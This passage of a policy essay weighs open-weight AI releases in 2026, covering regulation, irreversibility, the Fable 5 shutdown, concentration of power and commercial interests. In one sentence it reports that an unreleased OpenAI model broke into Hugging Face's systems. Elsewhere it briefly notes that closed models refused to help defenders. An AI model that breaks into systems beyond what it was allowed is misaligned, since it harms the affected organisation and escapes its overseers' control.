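| US ban or Entity List action | Not adopted by mid-October 2026 | None | Could keep the model off US hosts and out of law-abiding businesses |
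| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk | Little, unless the developer had business in California |
| EU AI Act | In force | Requires evaluation and safeguards, but not approval | Duties and possible fines if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| China's export list | Draft, with registration already required | Gives the state a record and could prohibit some releases | None |

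Only the AI Act formally applies to foreign developers before they publish, because it covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer with European customers has something to lose by ignoring the Act, but one without them could disregard it or exclude Europe in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that then built the model into its own product could take on the provider's duties, but someone who downloaded the weights for private use would not.

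In practice, the developer's own government is best placed to stop a release, and it will mainly consider its own interests. China or the US might allow a model that endangered the other country's hospitals more than its own. As long as the strongest open-weight models come from China, Chinese government decisions have more effect than any current US law on which capabilities Americans can download.

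NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions on weights would depend heavily on agreement between countries. A year later, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, so one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Even a modest agreement, such as a fixed period of joint testing before any frontier model's weights go public, could do more than a stricter law in one country. Britain and the United States tested K3 together within a week, but neither could stop the upload. China could have stopped it if it had taken part in the testing and the results had been alarming.

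## How irreversibility is argued for and against open release

Both sides in the debate over open weights agree that nobody can recall a published model, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to withhold weights or to publish them. In its July 2026 study of hacking ability, AISI treats irreversibility as both a drawback and a benefit, because developers permanently lose the option of withdrawing a model they publish, while users gain a model that its provider cannot change or discontinue.

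### Keeping dangerous models closed

The main argument against release has four premises:

1. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can correct the mistake.
2. A sufficiently capable model could help people do severe damage that nobody can repair.
3. Tests before release cannot rule this out.
4. A hosted service would bring many of the same benefits, and the developer could withdraw it.

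On this argument, developers should keep their most capable models closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) similarly argued that for some models then likely to appear soon, the risks of publishing could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should withhold those models, at least at first.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants to ban the open release of big models. Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, quote him comparing it to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. The comparison exaggerates what current models can do, because a bomb destroys things by itself, whereas someone with a model still needs a vulnerable target, or materials and laboratory skill. But it understates how easily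 models spread, because models, unlike bombs, can be copied for free.

The irreversibility argument against open release is strongest for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. It is weaker for routine hacking, where victims can often recover, and weakest for small models with no dangerous abilities.

An open letter from a group of companies, published by Microsoft in July 2026, disputes the premise about hosting on the grounds that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This is true, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems that month. But OpenAI could stop running the model once it knew what had happened. Even a hosted model that does serious harm can be easier to correct than a published one, provided nobody steals the weights.

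Scott Alexander accepts much of the case against open weights but would not act on it yet. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that governments will ban open weights after the first serious incident. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would fail and use up political influence that safety advocates need for dangers that give no warning. Hacking might cost billions of dollars before governments react, but he considers that survivable. He also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come before a catastrophic one.

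The difficulty is that a ban would stop only later releases. Waiting for a small attack is safe only if the models already public by then cannot help with a much larger one. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack in time. Suppose that attempts happen at random, once a year on average, and that public models take six months to go from doubling the effectiveness of an attack to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt during those six months is

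e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. With four attempts a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14%. Nobody knows either number. A warning also helps only if governments act on it before developers publish a more dangerous model.

### Testing instead of a ban

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Dario Amodei set out his position in a statement for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His argument is roughly this:

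- Open weights may carry more risk than hosted models, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them.
- Only tests can show how large that risk is and whether safeguards can reduce it.
- A ban on their use by US businesses would not affect the people most likely to misuse them.
- Governments should therefore require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

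Özcan and colleagues similarly think that risk assessment, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, should determine how open a release is. Amodei would also restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation. He thinks the chip controls would indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of US law.

Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. An open-weight model would have to pass without the classifiers and monitoring that a hosted one can rely on. If governments blocked every model that failed, a rule that treats open and closed models alike on paper could therefore end the release of the most capable open ones. Alexander finds Anthropic's position ambiguous. He says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, but the statement endorses only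 those without dangerous capabilities. Better safeguards, such as modular training, could change this.

The tests would also have to be global. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too. There is slight support for this hope in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which reports that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. That falls well short of an agreement to test models before release or to withhold those that fail.

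### Models nobody can switch off

Supporters of open weights have their own use for irreversibility:

1. A company that hosts a model, or a government with power over that company, can cut off its users.
2. Nobody can take published weights away from people who have saved a copy.
3. Hospitals, businesses and governments should not depend on a service that others can cut off.

They conclude that developers should publish weights and that organisations should use them. Melious, which hosts open-weight models in Europe, tells customers in *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch* that once the weights are running on European servers, "there is no central switch a foreign government can flip". It admits that export rules can still restrict weights at their source. The July letter applies the same reasoning to businesses, which can avoid depending on one supplier by running models themselves.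 Its signatories also concede that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that users can be cut off from AI models. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from European politicians. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

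US measures had already cut off access to digital services outside AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

Rival developers used the shutdown in their marketing. According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising borderless access, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to the US order, but Z.AI could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can have influenced little more than the timing and the advertising.

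The shutdown probably did limited damage in the short term. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that most tasks in the European economy did not need Anthropic's best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, and open-weight alternatives were only months behind. A second hosted supplier can therefore protect users against an order to one company, but not if the US government restricts every American developer at once. A saved copy of an open model would be most valuable in that case.

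But a saved copy is useful only to someone with a computer that can run it. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on rented American servers can lose access to the servers even though it keeps the model. The French council warns that the US government could cut off American services even in a data centre on French soil. An organisation that owns its chips avoids this risk until it needs new ones.

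Irreversibility also protects access only to models people already have. Suppose a country relies on an open-weight model four months behind the closed frontier, and all its suppliers then stop releasing weights. If closed developers keep up their pace, the country will be 16 months behind a year later. Its copy will still work as well as before, but attackers may have a much better model.

China's draft export rules of October 2026 show how this could happen. Users would keep the models they have, but Beijing could restrict later ones. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights, in introducing its article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

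Another article in Lawfare compares open weights to the Chinese equipment on which Ethiopia built its telephone network. Ethiopia came to depend on the network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because any competent company can host and adapt a published model without its developer's help. Still, a country that builds its public services around one family of models may find it expensive to switch to another.

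Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries work out what they depend on, use several suppliers and make it easy to switch. Open-weight models could be the fallback when a hosted service fails. This is a good reason to have some capable models that nobody can withdraw, but it does not require publishing every frontier model. A fallback only has to be good enough for essential work, such as running a hospital, which seldom requires the most advanced hacking capabilities.

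A government that switches off a hosted model may also weaken its own control over the next one. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting unilaterally might increase US leverage for a while but encourage allies to reduce their dependence. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicts that much of the world will as a result lean towards Chinese open-weight models, which have no off switch.

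### Concentrated power as the worse trap

Some advocates of open release accept that publishing weights is risky but think that keeping them closed could lead to a concentration of power that is worse and just as permanent. They reason that whoever controls the most capable AI will have great economic and political power. If only a few companies or governments have that power, they can use it to keep everyone else out, for example by shaping the rules for new competitors. Publishing weights gives others a share of the power before this happens.

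Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of "regulatory capture" if a handful of closed developers dominate. Alexander describes the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The July letter describes a small number of closed models as single points of failure. Seger considers the concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. This is consistent with her 2023 warning, which applied only to some highly capable models.

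*Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026), by Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection AI, offers some evidence of concentration. It cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through APIs. The estimate covers one moment, and market shares can change quickly. It also raises doubts about whether open release reduces concentration, because the three providers reached that share while companies could download Llama, R1 and other open-weight models for free.

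One reason may be that weights are only part of what a leading developer has. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that the advantage increasingly lies in everything around the model, including computing infrastructure, safety tools and the ability to improve products quickly. Alexander similarly argues that users can run an open model but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory can. They can adapt it to their own work, but training its successor takes far more computing power than most have.

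Publishing K3's weights made power over the model less concentrated, but not power over the computers that run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers within days of K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Krywko that publishing the weights would let the company benefit from capacity that others had already built. Publication therefore gave a larger role in supplying K3 to hosting companies, some of which are among the largest technology companies in the world.

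Amodei fears a permanent concentration of power too, but in the hands of an authoritarian state. His main concern is that such a government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the country's companies publish weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. Open models might narrow the gap between that army and everyone else, but the army could use them too.

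How soon power might become locked in also matters, because a developer that withholds a model can usually publish it later. Suppose that publishing now carries a 5% chance of a disaster that waiting would avoid. Suppose also that each year of closure carries a chance of an equally bad and permanent concentration of power, which publishing would prevent. The table shows how long a developer could wait before closure became the greater risk:

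| Yearly chance of permanent concentration | If publishing would prevent all of it | If publishing would prevent half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 5 years | About 10 years |
| 3% | About 20 months | About 3.5 years |
| 10% | About 6 months | About 1 year |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger of misuse can still disagree about release. Someone who expects a few companies to take control within a few years has little reason to delay release. For someone who expects this to take longer, the argument is a reason to oppose permanent closure but not a delay of several months.

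The argument about concentration of power is also stronger against a general ban than for any particular release. If DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI keep publishing open models, one more closed model will hardly concentrate power. A worldwide ban on capable open models could, because everyone would then depend on the companies that host capable models.

### Whether withholding is futile

Developers can also argue that someone else will publish anyway. If an equivalent model is public, or soon will be, withholding this one deprives legitimate users without stopping criminals. Alexander puts this as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". R Street's *Model Panic* applies the argument to countries, saying that the United States cedes ground to China by fearing open models. The July letter also warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

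How much this supports depends on what is already public:

| The model a developer might publish | Example | When the public gets an equivalent otherwise | What the futility argument supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than the strongest open-weight model | Amazon's Ergo, on a general index | It already has one | Releasing the model |
| Better than any open-weight model, but behind the best closed ones | Kimi K3 in July 2026 | When another developer publishes one | At most, that withholding would gain little time |
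| Level with the best closed models | Claude Fable 5.1, if Anthropic had published it at launch | After the capability lag, recently two to ten months | Very little, because nothing equivalent is public |

For a model in the first row, the argument is good if the public equivalent matches it in every dangerous area and costs no more to run. Publishing a model that matched K3 but fitted on a gaming graphics card would add no new ability, but it would remove a control that still works, because people who now depend on a host could run a model with K3's abilities themselves.

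For a new frontier model, the argument that others will soon publish a comparable one depends mostly on how soon. Even if a rival is certain to publish within six months, defenders can use that time to prepare. The claim that others will publish can also be self-fulfilling, if each developer releases a model because it expects the others to.

People can easily overstate how close the public equivalent is. R Street puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models, but AISI found it four to seven months behind in hacking. A developer that relied on R Street's figure could conclude that nothing was left to protect.

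Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that because Chinese models dominate open weights, the United States should develop safer open-weight models. These would give businesses and researchers a better choice and might reduce accidents. They would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals could keep using the least protected model. The case for matching Chinese releases would also weaken if Beijing's new export rules ended those releases.

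It is hard to defend the same release by arguing both that withholding the model would be futile and that publishing it would counter the concentration of power. Withholding is futile only if equivalent models are already public, and in that case publishing another does little to spread power.

### Commercial interests on both sides

Nearly every company in this debate stands to gain from its position. The July letter's signatories include Nvidia, AMD and Dell, which sell the hardware that open models run on, and hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. Reflection AI, where Kostanyan works, develops open-weight models. Anthropic earns its revenue from hosted models and competes with free alternatives. It did not sign the letter, and it called Z.AI's GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk in a September report, according to *Media Monitor*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open weights would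 protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

Governments have interests as well. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for.

The French council goes further and argues that large technology companies talk of catastrophic risk as a strategy to justify their control and revenues. That may explain why some companies emphasise the danger, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. The council's explanation also fits the facts poorly. Google and OpenAI both signed the July letter, even though they keep their strongest models closed. AISI, which warns of an irreversible risk of misuse, is a government body with no models to sell.

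A company's public positions are also not always consistent. According to Krywko, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI signed the letter within days of its publication, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*.

An advocate's interests are more useful as a guide to which evidence to check. Kostanyan highlights the Hugging Face break-in, where an open model helped the defenders after closed ones had refused. Amodei highlights biology, where defences take longest to build. Both examples are real, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture of how open weights affect security.
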